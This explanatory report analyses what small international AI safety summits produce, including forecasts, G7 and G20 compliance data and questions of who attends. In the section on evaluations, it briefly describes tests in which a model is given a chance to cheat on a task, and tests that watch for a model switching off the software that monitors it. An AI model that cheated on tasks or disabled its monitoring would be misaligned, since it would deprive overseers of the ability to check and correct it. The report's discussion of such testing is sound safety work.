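# What small international AI safety summits can realistically achieve

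## What a small AI safety summit is and what it can produce

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people, at the Élysée Palace in Paris and by video, to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the participants included heads of state and government, the US Treasury Secretary, UN representatives, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The meeting ended with one signed text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories promise to work together on testing the most capable AI models and reporting serious incidents.

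Two other meetings in late 2026 were of the same type. In September, King Charles III hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles that grew out of the September meeting, according to the Associated Press story *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, published by WSOC-TV.

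These meetings exist alongside a series of larger official summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is next, in 2027. (The Paris summit of February 2025 is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026.) *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 participants at Bletchley, the same 28 in Seoul, and more than 90 countries expected in Paris.

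### Size, length and guest list

A small summit is a meeting of roughly 10 to 150 invited people from several countries, lasting from a few hours to a few days. Neither attendance limit is official. The upper one is based roughly on how long it takes for everyone to speak. If each person speaks for three minutes, a single round of remarks takes two and a half hours with 50 people and seven and a half hours, a whole working day, with 150. At larger meetings, most people only listen.

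Attendance at the Paris meeting was by invitation, and guests did not have to sign the Paris Call. Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry figures. Unlike member states at the UN General Assembly, nobody had a right to a seat. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six signatory countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States took part but did not sign. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, all on ABC Color's list of participants, are not among the six either. Macron nonetheless wrote, in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduced, that he had secured commitments "from everyone". Anyone judging such a meeting therefore needs to check who signed as well as who attended.

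The Delhi summit, by contrast, combined a large trade exhibition, a conference and a meeting of governments at one site. It ran for most of a week and drew delegations from more than 100 countries. Attendance figures differ. The AFP report in Free Malaysia Today puts attendance in the tens of thousands, while the Indian government's Digital India (2026) gives about 600,000 in person. The minister in charge claimed more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). Part of the gap probably comes from whether the figures include exhibition visitors, but Delhi was a mass summit on any of these figures.

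A standing international organisation also differs from a small summit in that it continues to exist between meetings. It has members, a budget and a secretariat, meaning permanent staff who prepare meetings and track what the members promised. The example people in AI policy cite most often is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some people have wanted a summit to found such a body. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Anne Bouverot, who headed the February 2025 Paris summit, had called for that summit to launch a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing.

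In a treaty negotiation, diplomats with authority to commit their states work through a text article by article, usually over years, and each state then has to ratify the result at home. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was made this way. Companies are not parties to such negotiations, but at a small summit they can sit next to presidents and sign the same document. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco says the defining traits of the AI summits should include the presence of companies and civil society, a focus on advanced AI, and an agenda close to the work of government testing bodies.

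In practice, small and large summits are not always separate. The two-day Bletchley summit contained a smaller one, since only some of the countries present on the first day took part in the leaders' session on the second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the whole series as having two tracks, a large one that includes China and a smaller one for allies of the United States.

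### Models, tests and thresholds

Most of the argument at these meetings concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time. A model that qualified two years ago may be ordinary today, so a summit text that defines the term by naming particular products will soon be out of date.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. To test what a model can do, a tester might put it in a sealed imitation of a company's computer network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. To test what it tends to do, the tester might give it a harmless office task, leave a way to cheat, and count how often the model cheats. The Paris signatories want evaluations to focus on misuse in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control,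 where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Nobody can stage a real loss of control, so testers look for behavior that could contribute to it, such as a model switching off the software that monitors it.

A score creates an obligation only when it is tied to a threshold, a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might set a threshold at completing the break-in above without human help, and promise not to release a model that reaches it until outside testers have failed to get past the model's safeguards. Much of the dispute is over who sets thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written their own framework before the Seoul summit, where governments agreed that states should also define thresholds and decide how to respond when a model reaches one.

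Governments need their own testers to judge any of this. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some, including the British one, now call themselves security institutes. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts the creation of these institutes among the concrete results of the early summits. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links the institutes, and the Paris signatories intend to build on its work.

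A binding text creates a legal duty for the states that ratify it or for the companies under their law, while a non-binding text creates an expectation, and breaking it harms the signatory's reputation at most. Whether a text is binding is separate from how specific it is, though people often take "binding" to mean strict and "voluntary" to mean vague. A treaty can oblige its parties to do something so general that nobody could say when they had failed, and a company can promise, with no legal penalty for failing, to publish a particular test result by a particular date.

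### Seven kinds of outcome

The outcomes below run from the one that takes the least agreement and the least later work to the one that takes the most.

1. A meeting with no text. People talk, and each participant gives their own account afterwards. The 27 leaders of the European Union met informally in Dublin on 13 November 2026, their first summit on AI, and Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported speeches and plans but no joint document. A host can also write up the talk without asking anyone to sign it, as St George’s House's *AI* (2023) did after a two-day consultation in October 2023.

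2. A statement of principles. This is an agreed text that says what should hold, without naming who must do what by when. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe".

3. A voluntary commitment. Someone in particular promises to do a specific thing, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise. In Seoul, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts, developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI undertook to write and apply safety frameworks for their frontier models.

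4. A channel for warnings. Governments or companies agree whom to tell, and how, when something goes badly wrong. The Paris signatories promised to strengthen early warning of serious incidents and to study a dedicated mechanism for it, so this example is still a plan.

5. An advisory body. Experts report to governments on the state of the evidence, more than once. Bengio chairs the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which appeared in an interim version at Seoul and in full at the Paris summit of February 2025.

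6. A shared technical standard. Everyone tests or reports in the same way, so that one laboratory's result means something to another. The Paris signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standardised formats and to collect them in a public repository. This too is a promise so far.

7. A binding rule. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose principles appear in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, binds the states that ratify it. It came out of negotiations in a standing organisation, not out of a summit.

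The outcomes are ordered by how much effort they take, not by how much good they do. A company can keep a voluntary commitment on its own. A warning channel works only if someone at the other end answers and knows what to do. An advisory body needs members, money and a mandate. A standard requires people to agree on details, even units and file formats, that a statement of principles can leave out. A binding rule requires all of this plus action by parliaments.

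A single meeting can produce several of the listed kinds of outcome. Seoul produced a declaration, a set of company commitments and the interim scientific report. The Paris Call puts principles, voluntary commitments, a planned warning mechanism and a promised standard into one document, so it makes more sense to classify each clause by kind of outcome than to start by asking whether the whole document was a success.

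### From first draft to follow-up

The work starts when a host decides to hold a meeting and chooses the subject and guests. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* observes that the main focus in the official series has largely followed the host country's national priorities rather than a consistent theme. Velasco and colleagues identify five things organisers must settle: the hosting arrangement, the form of the secretariat, the participants, the agenda, and how often to meet.

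Officials called sherpas then negotiate the summit's text before the leaders meet. The host's sherpa circulates a draft, the other delegations send back changes, and disputed words stay in brackets until someone gives way or the sentence is cut. This usually takes weeks, and by the eve of the meeting little may be left to argue about. For example, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a note to EU member states, dated 7 February, with the statement of the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February attached, ready for adoption. The only change it announces is a minor one to the title. At Bletchley, the British government published the declaration on the first of the summit's two days.

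The leaders deal with the few points that officials could not settle, and sometimes with the question of who will sign. India's government said it held back the Delhi declaration for a day to collect as many signatures as possible, and 86 countries eventually signed.

Some hosts instead meet first and develop the text afterwards. At the September gathering at Dumfries House, participants considered whether they could support a common set of principles at all. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the text was then developed in confidential discussions, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings leaders together for private talks, ran until the December launch. A host who meets first does not need a finished draft for the meeting, but has to keep busy people engaged for months afterwards.

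Either way, the summit day is the shortest part of the process. The Paris meeting continued talks that political leaders and company heads had held nearly five months earlier, at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has allowed about a year for a global agreement on AI, telling a parliamentary committee that he wants world leaders to ratify one at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

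After the meeting, people who may not have been in the room have to act on the text. Officials have to find a budget and name someone responsible, and company staff who run the tests have to fit the promise into a release schedule. The Élysée's communiqué on the Paris Call set no timetable for this and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and a small summit has no secretariat of its own to follow up. Outsiders sometimes do part of this work. Partnership on AI, for example, promises in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on the commitments made at the official summits, including past ones.

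## Estimating in advance what a meeting will deliver

Suppose a host plans a one-day meeting of thirty people with a single goal, which is for each government present to name, within six months, an office that takes reports of serious AI incidents at any hour. Before sending invitations, the host wants to know how likely that is. Nobody can say precisely, but research institutes asked much the same questions in assessments they wrote before the official summits, and the host can now compare some of their answers with what happened.

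### What to ask before the meeting

The host first has to name the outcome it wants. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reports on a workshop held a few months before the Bletchley summit by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Experts at the workshop sorted the possible results into six groups: joint statements and commitments by states, first steps towards new international institutions, wider use of British policy ideas, promises by AI companies, better understanding of the risks, and an agreement to keep meeting. A host who only wants "progress" will find some in any of these groups, so an estimate would be pointless. The incident office is a commitment by states, and anyone can check six months later whether it exists.

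The estimate also depends on whose consent the outcome needs. Any government can open an office on its own, but hearing about accidents with the most capable models requires the United States and China to take part. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that without those two countries the official summits risked becoming "a largely empty exercise".

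Outsiders will find it hardest to learn whether the necessary parties already agree in private. Late acceptances are one clue. Six days before Bletchley, Gill (2023) noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that the American vice president had confirmed her attendance only that day and that the president of the European Commission had not yet confirmed hers. Another clue is a host who quietly stops mentioning an earlier ambition.

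A draft should exist before anyone travels, because one day is too short to write a text from scratch. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, counts the energy governments put into negotiations beforehand as one measure of how ambitiously they take part.

Someone also has to pay for the follow-up and run it. The incident office needs night staff, an up-to-date contact list and occasional test calls. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend setting up processes that carry work from one summit to the next, such as a yearly request for companies' safety reports with comments by independent experts.

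Last, the host should ask what would happen without the meeting. Garfinkel and Heim apply this question to companies, and argue that the promises worth seeking are those companies would not make by default, because of commercial pressure and legal limits on coordination. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) argues that, at the time of Bletchley, cooperation on long-term risks did not seem about to start in any other forum. If most of the thirty guests' governments would open an incident office anyway, the meeting adds little more than a common date.

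### Forecasts before Bletchley

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is a good test because several people wrote down their expectations beforehand. The GovAI workshop's baseline goal was a shared statement that extreme safety risks are a global priority. Its more ambitious ideas included commitments by companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause development after certain test results.

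Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published six days before the meeting, made the firmer forecast that the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework. In the institute's view, the summit could still succeed by establishing a shared understanding of the major risks, offering ways to fill gaps in governments' knowledge, and starting a process that gave due weight to countries with little AI capacity. Another test was whether another country would agree to host the next summit. On the opening day, TRT World wrote that the UK government had reportedly scaled back ideas such as launching a new regulatory body because other governments seemed unenthusiastic.

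No such body or framework emerged. According to *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), the summit instead produced the Bletchley Declaration; an agreement that governments would test AI models and developers would submit them; a permanent British safety institute; an international advisory panel, with a scientific report to follow; and a series of further summits. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like the upper end of plausible outcomes. Hawes and Hall also thought the summit did better than many people had expected, though they noted that the organisers had left out existing harms and many civil society groups.

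Bletchley achieved something in each of the workshop's six groups. The groups are so broad, though, that a bad summit could also have achieved something in most of them. Gill's list does not include the stronger promises that the workshop imagined companies making. *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) found that even the testing agreement was short on detail.

Chatham House's forecast was right, but it was also fairly safe by then. On the day it appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech in which he announced the safety institute, proposed the expert panel and promised to push hard for a first international statement on the risks. All three came about within eight days. This is probably because a host who speaks publicly a week before a meeting mostly names things the other delegations have already accepted, since no host wants to promise something the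 meeting then fails to deliver. The host's last speech is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the first press release, but less useful to a planner, who has to decide months earlier.

Gill's first article proposed a longer-term test, in which the gamble would have paid off if, three years later, Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Those three years ended in October 2026. Much of that structure now exists, in the form of Bengio's scientific report and a network of institutes. But the most recent agreement came from Paris, and Britain did not sign it. The gamble seems to have been half a success, which no one could have known the day after the summit.

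### Seoul and the February 2025 summit in Paris

Before the second summit, in Seoul, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed three goals: to clarify the need for progress in AI safety, to show what had improved since Bletchley, and to begin a long-term plan for the series. For each goal, they listed items concrete enough to check.

The results were good where a few people were already at work. Bengio's group had its interim report ready. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which was close to the recommendation that companies commit to sharing and following safety policies. There was less progress on the long-term plan. Garfinkel and colleagues had wanted a fuller statement of the series' purpose and a working group on whether the world needs new institutions for AI. Eight months after Seoul, Dennis and colleagues were still asking for a clear scope, a regular schedule and an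 open method of choosing hosts, and they did not mention such a working group in their account of the series' achievements.

GovAI's advice matched the results, but this is not independent evidence that GovAI forecasts well, because the organisers may have followed its advice. GovAI was close to the people running the process, and in November 2024 it co-hosted a conference on the companies' commitments with the British institute.

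Dennis and colleagues named three criteria for the Paris summit in February 2025. The first, securing the future of the series, was met in the narrow sense that Delhi followed a year later and Geneva is due in 2027. But the gap between summits has grown from the six to nine months they thought might suit the pace of AI to about a year or more.

The second criterion Dennis and colleagues set was senior engagement from both the United States and China. They were right to warn that the new American administration's attitude was unclear. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) records that the United States and Britain rejected the final statement, which 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted. Dennis and colleagues had discussed only the United States and China as doubtful participants, yet Britain, which had founded the series, also refused. Its refusal shows how much a change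 of political mood can upset an assessment that considers only the obviously difficult parties.

The third criterion was progress on earlier promises, with new targets. The full scientific report appeared on time. Studies of company compliance show that some companies kept their promises better than others.

None of these assessments gave a probability. The GovAI pieces recommend aims for a summit, which is useful to an organiser, but aims are not predictions that can turn out right or wrong. Estimating probabilities requires counting what past meetings produced.

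### Counting what small meetings produced

The table covers small AI meetings from 2023 to December 2026 for which public sources give at least a date and a result. It leaves out the February 2025 summit in Paris, to which France invited nearly 1,000 people, and the mass summit in Delhi. For Bletchley and Seoul, the sources give the number of governments, which is smaller than the number of people who attended. The last row is based on Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), which describes a palace reception with the prime minister and AI industry leaders.

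| Meeting | Date | Size | Length | Kind of outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | two days | principles, voluntary commitment, advisory body | Gill; Hawes and Hall |
| Seoul | May 2024 | about 30 governments | one day | principles, voluntary commitments, interim report of the advisory body | Dennis and colleagues |
| Conference on the companies' commitments | November 2024 | not stated | not stated | no new text; companies reported on their frameworks | Dennis and colleagues |
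| Dumfries House | September 2026 | not stated | not stated | no text at the meeting | IT-Online |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | about 50 people | one day | principles, voluntary commitments, planned warning channel, promised standard | ABC Color; Élysée |
| EU leaders in Dublin | 13 November 2026 | 27 leaders | one day | no joint text | Boursorama |
| Buckingham Palace | 4 December 2026 | not stated | a reception | principles | Khaleej Times |

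Four of the seven meetings ended with or launched a statement of principles. Three produced voluntary commitments, three produced no new text, and none produced a binding rule. The same advisory body counts twice because Bletchley created it and Seoul heard from it. A warning channel and a technical standard appear once each, both in the Paris Call.

Small choices change these counts. Dumfries House and Buckingham Palace began and ended the same process, and counting them as one meeting gives principles in four cases out of six. All three meetings that produced specific promises also issued principles, which suggests that hosts add promises to a general text that everyone can accept.

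A bigger problem with the table is that meetings that produce nothing seldom leave a record. The GovAI workshop was a small private meeting, and outsiders know of it because two of its hosts wrote a blog post. The same goes for the consultation at St George's House in October 2023. If the confidential talks after Dumfries House had collapsed, the September gathering would now look like a social occasion, and nobody would list it as a failed attempt at principles.

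Three of the seven recorded meetings, or 43 per cent, produced specific promises. If seven unrecorded meetings took place in the same years and produced nothing, the true share is three in fourteen, or 21 per cent. No one knows how many unrecorded meetings there were. The table also omits some groups of small meetings, including private dialogues between scientists, talks between the American and Chinese governments, and working meetings of the safety institutes. Some of those publish statements, so adding them could raise or lower the shares.

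### How often governments keep summit promises

A signed commitment matters only if the signatory acts on it. Small AI summits have produced too few cases to calculate how often that happens, but the G7 and the G20 have decades of data. The G7 consists of seven large democracies and the European Union, and the G20 is a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil. Two volunteer research groups at the University of Toronto give G7 and G20 members compliance scores, which rate how far each government carried out a promise.

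After each summit the researchers go through the official texts and identify every commitment. They then select a few and search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or for doing the opposite. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the formula that turns an average score S into a percentage P:

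P = 50 × (S + 1)

A score of +1 converts to 100 per cent, 0 to 50 per cent and −1 to 0. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the latest G7 results, an average of +0.61, or 80 per cent, for 20 of 148 promises. The three previous summits scored 92, 96 and 90 per cent. Wu and Kaur report +0.40, or 70 per cent, for the 2024 G20 summit, down from 85 per cent in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*.

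A government that has only started on a promise earns 50 per cent, so an average score of 80 per cent does not mean that governments kept 80 per cent of their promises. If every member did half the job on every promise, the average would be 50 per cent even though no promise had been kept. The share of ratings that are +1, which means the member fully kept the promise, is a better basis for an estimate. That share is 66 per cent in the G7 report (106 of 160 ratings) and 50 per cent in the G20 report (135 of 272). Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, give similar long-run figures, with 62 per cent of commitments fully met for the G7 and 54 per cent for the G20.

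The forum matters too. The United States scored 73 per cent on its G7 promises and 27 per cent on its G20 promises over two overlapping periods. The promises differed, so the forum may not explain the whole gap, but planners should be wary of using a single reliability rate for a country.

Kirton finds that the G7's AI promises since 2018 score 92 per cent on average, against 78 per cent for its promises on all subjects, but only four AI promises were assessed. In *G7 France*, Scott pools AI with digital and quantum technology and gets an average of 74 per cent across 22 assessed promises, slightly below the G7's overall average. The two AI promises in the latest G7 report scored 88 per cent each, but they were about helping small businesses adopt AI and using AI in energy systems, and neither committed governments to making AI safer.

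### High scores on easy promises

At the New Delhi summit of 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". All twenty members scored +1 in the summit's compliance report. Raina and Batra (2024) explain there that spoken affirmation could count as action and that a government did not have to start anything new. The evidence for Argentina's score includes a seminar on web accessibility that had a panel on AI. Under these rules, a government with any interest in AI seems very unlikely to have failed.

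Two years earlier, in Rome, the leaders had promised to advance the G20's AI principles. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) counted members as fully compliant only if they took strong action in five areas, from research funding to training workers, and at least some of it had to address small businesses. Strong action meant money, changes in law or new institutions, not only declarations and talks. Average compliance was 73 per cent, and ten of the twenty members complied fully, compared with all of them when the raters accepted talk alone.

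The raters do not ask whether a government would have acted anyway, so a high score on an easy promise does not show that the promise changed what anyone did. Summit texts contain many easy promises. According to the G20 Research Group, most of the 195 commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit were weak and largely promised to continue existing work. The researchers also choose promises that members can make some progress on within a year, which leaves out many of the harder ones.

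Rapson and Kirton looked for features that go with better compliance. In the G20, their model links a meeting of ministers before the summit with a 55 per cent higher likelihood of compliance, and more binding language with a 37 per cent higher likelihood. It links naming a date with a 40 per cent lower likelihood, and mentioning money with a 55 per cent lower one. A government can clearly miss a dated promise, whereas a speech can be enough for a vague one to count as kept, so the lower figure for dated promises does not show that dates are harmful. All the features together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in compliance in the G7 and 8 per cent in the G20, so most of what decides compliance is outside the drafters' control.

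### A worked estimate

In the earlier example of the thirty people and the incident office, the host wants both the United States and China to sign and then to open their offices on time. That requires four events, and the chance that all four happen is the product of each one's chance, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| What has to happen | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting produces specific promises at all | 0.43 | three of seven meetings in the table |
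| The incident office is one of them | 0.50 | assumption |
| The United States and China both sign | 0.33 | one of three cases |
| Both fully comply | 0.29 | 0.54 × 0.54, the G20's long-run rate for each |

The three cases in the third row are the small summits that asked several governments to sign a text. China and the United States both signed at Bletchley, but China did not sign the Seoul Declaration and the United States did not sign the Paris Call. Multiplying the four numbers gives a chance of about 2 per cent.

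The figure is rough because one case in three is very thin evidence and because multiplying 0.54 by itself assumes that the two governments decide independently. They might well watch each other and either both open an office or both decline, which would put the last number closer to 0.54. With more hopeful values (0.75 for the second row, 0.60 for the third and 0.54 for the fourth), the result is 10 per cent. With less hopeful ones (0.25, 0.10 and 0.29), it is 0.3 per cent. Even 10 per cent is low for a meeting that someone might announce as a breakthrough.

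The host can change the plan instead of the numbers, for example by making a promise that needs only a group of willing governments, as with the six countries that signed the Paris Call. The chance of signature might then be 0.90, which is an assumption, and the G7's long-run rate of 0.62 is a reasonable guess for whether any one of them complies. The chance that a given government in the group opens its office because of, or at least after, its promise at the meeting becomes 0.43 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.62, or 12 per cent.

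If officials also settle the wording before the invitations go out, the promise is almost certain to be in the text. Replacing the first two numbers with a single 0.90, again an assumption, raises the result to 50 per cent. Most of the gain comes from work done before the meeting, and the drawback is that the two countries with the most capable models may not attend.

Two corrections lower the figure again. First, the promise has a deadline, and G20 members have complied less with promises that have one. Second, some governments would have opened an office anyway. If half of those that comply would have done so, the meeting accounts for 25 per cent, not 50. The host can improve all these assumptions by phoning each government to ask whether it has the money for the office, who would run it, and whether it already has one planned.

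## Deciding who is in the room

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether to bring together a few willing governments or a wider group, mostly in connection with trade, climate change and arms control.

### The case for small groups

The best-known argument for small meetings comes from the journalist Moisés Naím's 2009 essay *Minilateralism*. He wanted governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and invite the smallest number whose actions would have the largest effect on a given problem. He put that number at about 20 for trade and for climate change, and 21 for nuclear proliferation. He based the trade figure on the G20, which accounted for 85 per cent of the world economy. Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and answered that a small group could reach a deal first and let others join on the same terms.

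The theory behind such numbers concerns public goods, which benefit even those who did not help pay for them. Suppose a government spends 5 million dollars on testing AI models and publishes the results, which are worth 1 million to every government, including itself. If it does this alone, it loses 4 million. If five governments each do this, they break even, and if six do, each gains 1 million. Six is the smallest group that gains from acting without the others, even though all other countries read the results for free.

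A group of six is also more stable than a group of twenty. If one of the six stops testing, the other five only break even and have no reason to continue, so the one that stopped loses its gain too. If one of twenty stops, the other nineteen still gain 14 million each and will probably carry on. The one that stopped then gains 19 million without testing, up from a net 15 million. Duncan Snidal, one of the theorists cited in Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), used simple models to argue that cooperation can survive the decline of a dominant country, because a few others may be able to provide the public good together.

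Patrick (2015), in *The New “New Multilateralism”*, is more sceptical. He accepts that small groups are quick and flexible, and that rivals can cooperate in them while quarrelling elsewhere. But he found little evidence that small groups achieve more than large organisations. The Major Economies Forum brought together the 17 largest emitters of greenhouse gases, close to the number Naím recommended, but Patrick called its achievements negligible. It mostly released summaries by the chair. The most promising climate agreement at the time came from only two countries, China and the United States.

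Patrick doubts that a small group does better than a large one when its members strongly disagree about what to do. He also warns that governments may shop around for the forum that suits them, and that the benefits may go only to members. Countries in a group with a single subject find it harder to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. At an AI meeting without trade ministers, for instance, nobody can offer easier access to chips in return for access to test results.

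### Speaking time, pairs and agreement

Some effects of group size can be calculated. In six hours of discussion, *n* people have an average of 360/*n* minutes each, and they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each party independently accepts a clause with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.95 to the power *n*. The largest *n* in the table is the number of countries that signed the Delhi declaration.

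| Number | Minutes each in six hours | Pairs | Chance that all accept a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 36 | 63% |
| 30 | 12 | 435 | 21% |
| 50 | 7 | 1,225 | 8% |
| 86 | 4 | 3,655 | 1% |

One-on-one conversations matter because people often use them to settle a disagreement or find out that they have one. If thirty guests pair off for five minutes at a time, they need 29 rounds, or nearly two and a half hours, for everyone to meet everyone else. That leaves about 7 minutes per guest for the joint session. Nine guests can all meet one another in 45 minutes.

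The last column counts parties, not people. A meeting of thirty people may include only nine parties that have to approve the text, because ministers bring advisers and some guests are there only to give expert advice. But a text has more than one clause, and with nine parties and ten clauses, the chance that every party accepts every clause is again about 1 per cent.

Eighty-six countries signed the Delhi declaration, though by this calculation it should almost certainly have failed. The calculation assumes that a clause is fixed, but sherpas find out who objects and weaken the clause until the objections stop. For example, a draft might say that developers will give every signatory's safety institute access to a new model thirty days before release. After a few rounds, it might say only that developers will support testing where appropriate. For an even chance that all 86 countries accept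 a clause, each must be 99.2 per cent likely to accept it, compared with 92.6 per cent for nine parties. A larger group therefore usually agrees on a weaker text rather than failing to agree.

Objections are not independent either, since close allies often dislike the same words, and this makes unanimity likelier than the table suggests.

Weakening a text can also lose signatures. Britain refused to sign the February 2025 Paris summit statement partly because it found the text too weak. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security.

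### When a necessary party does not sign

The United States attended the Paris meeting of November 2026 but did not sign the Paris Call. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the list of signatories as the Canadian prime minister's office released it. The list has the six countries, ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four organisations outside government and business. Other important parties are also missing from it, including China, the European Union, Google, Meta and xAI. It remains open, so a planner should check for additions.

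At least three of the ten companies that signed did not take part in the meeting, since ABC Color counted executives from only seven companies there, in person or by video. Some governments that did not sign still offered technical help. The British prime minister proposed using the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews, and the Japanese prime minister called for more exchanges on risk assessment. She also said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may be why Japan did not sign.

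How much the absences matter depends on whether the outcome requires the absent party to act. A statement of principles is still possible, though it carries less authority. An advisory body can also still work, because it can recruit American and Chinese scientists as individuals. OpenAI can keep a promise that Google has not made, at least until it loses customers by doing so. A shared format for test results is useful even if only some companies adopt it, though their models will be hard to compare with those of companies that did not.

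Absences weaken a warning channel more. Anthropic and OpenAI could report incidents through one set up under the Paris Call, but an accident at Meta or at a Chinese developer might never reach it. Absences would most weaken an agreement to slow down or limit development, because the absent developers could carry on, which would give the signatories a strong reason to abandon the limit.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a precedent. Kahler notes that by 1989 three of the countries likely to become the largest consumers of these chemicals had ratified it, but only fourteen developing countries had joined. He considered the threat to the agreement real because growing use outside the treaty could have cancelled out much of the reduction inside it.

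### Can middle powers act without the United States and China?

Middle powers could respond to the absence of the largest powers by forming a coalition. These are countries such as Canada, France, Britain and Japan, which have money and expertise but do not lead in AI. The idea became more urgent in June 2026, when a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. At the G7 summit a few days later, Macron called the directive "strictly nationalist" and urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself (Associated Press, via KSAT).

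That same week, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that many of them saw the United States and China as racing each other and uninterested in safeguards, and so thought other countries would themselves have to create an authority over AI companies. One participant, back from California, said some staff at the leading American companies wanted this too, because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith.

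The main objection is that middle powers lack leverage. An adviser at the same meeting said that if the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The United States, by contrast, had just stopped companies from offering two models abroad. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, since several countries together might have the bargaining power that Canada lacks.

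Britain had a similar problem in September 2026. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that neither the British institute nor any other safety body outside the United States had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. The institute told members of parliament this itself, but did not say whether its American counterpart had shared the results of its own tests. Britain has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, so the episode suggests that expertise alone does not secure access. Reporter.gr does not explain why the institute was left out. If Anthropic made the decision, a small summit that included the company might be able to negotiate access, but it could not negotiate over an order from the US government.

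Middle powers have some means of pressure. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament who has proposed a British law on monitoring AI models, wants to require companies to submit their models for testing in Britain before deploying them there. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they cut off foreign customers at will. Patrick describes how the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, presses outsiders to cooperate by publicly naming those that don't. But the United States belongs to that group, and the power of the American financial system backs the group's warnings.

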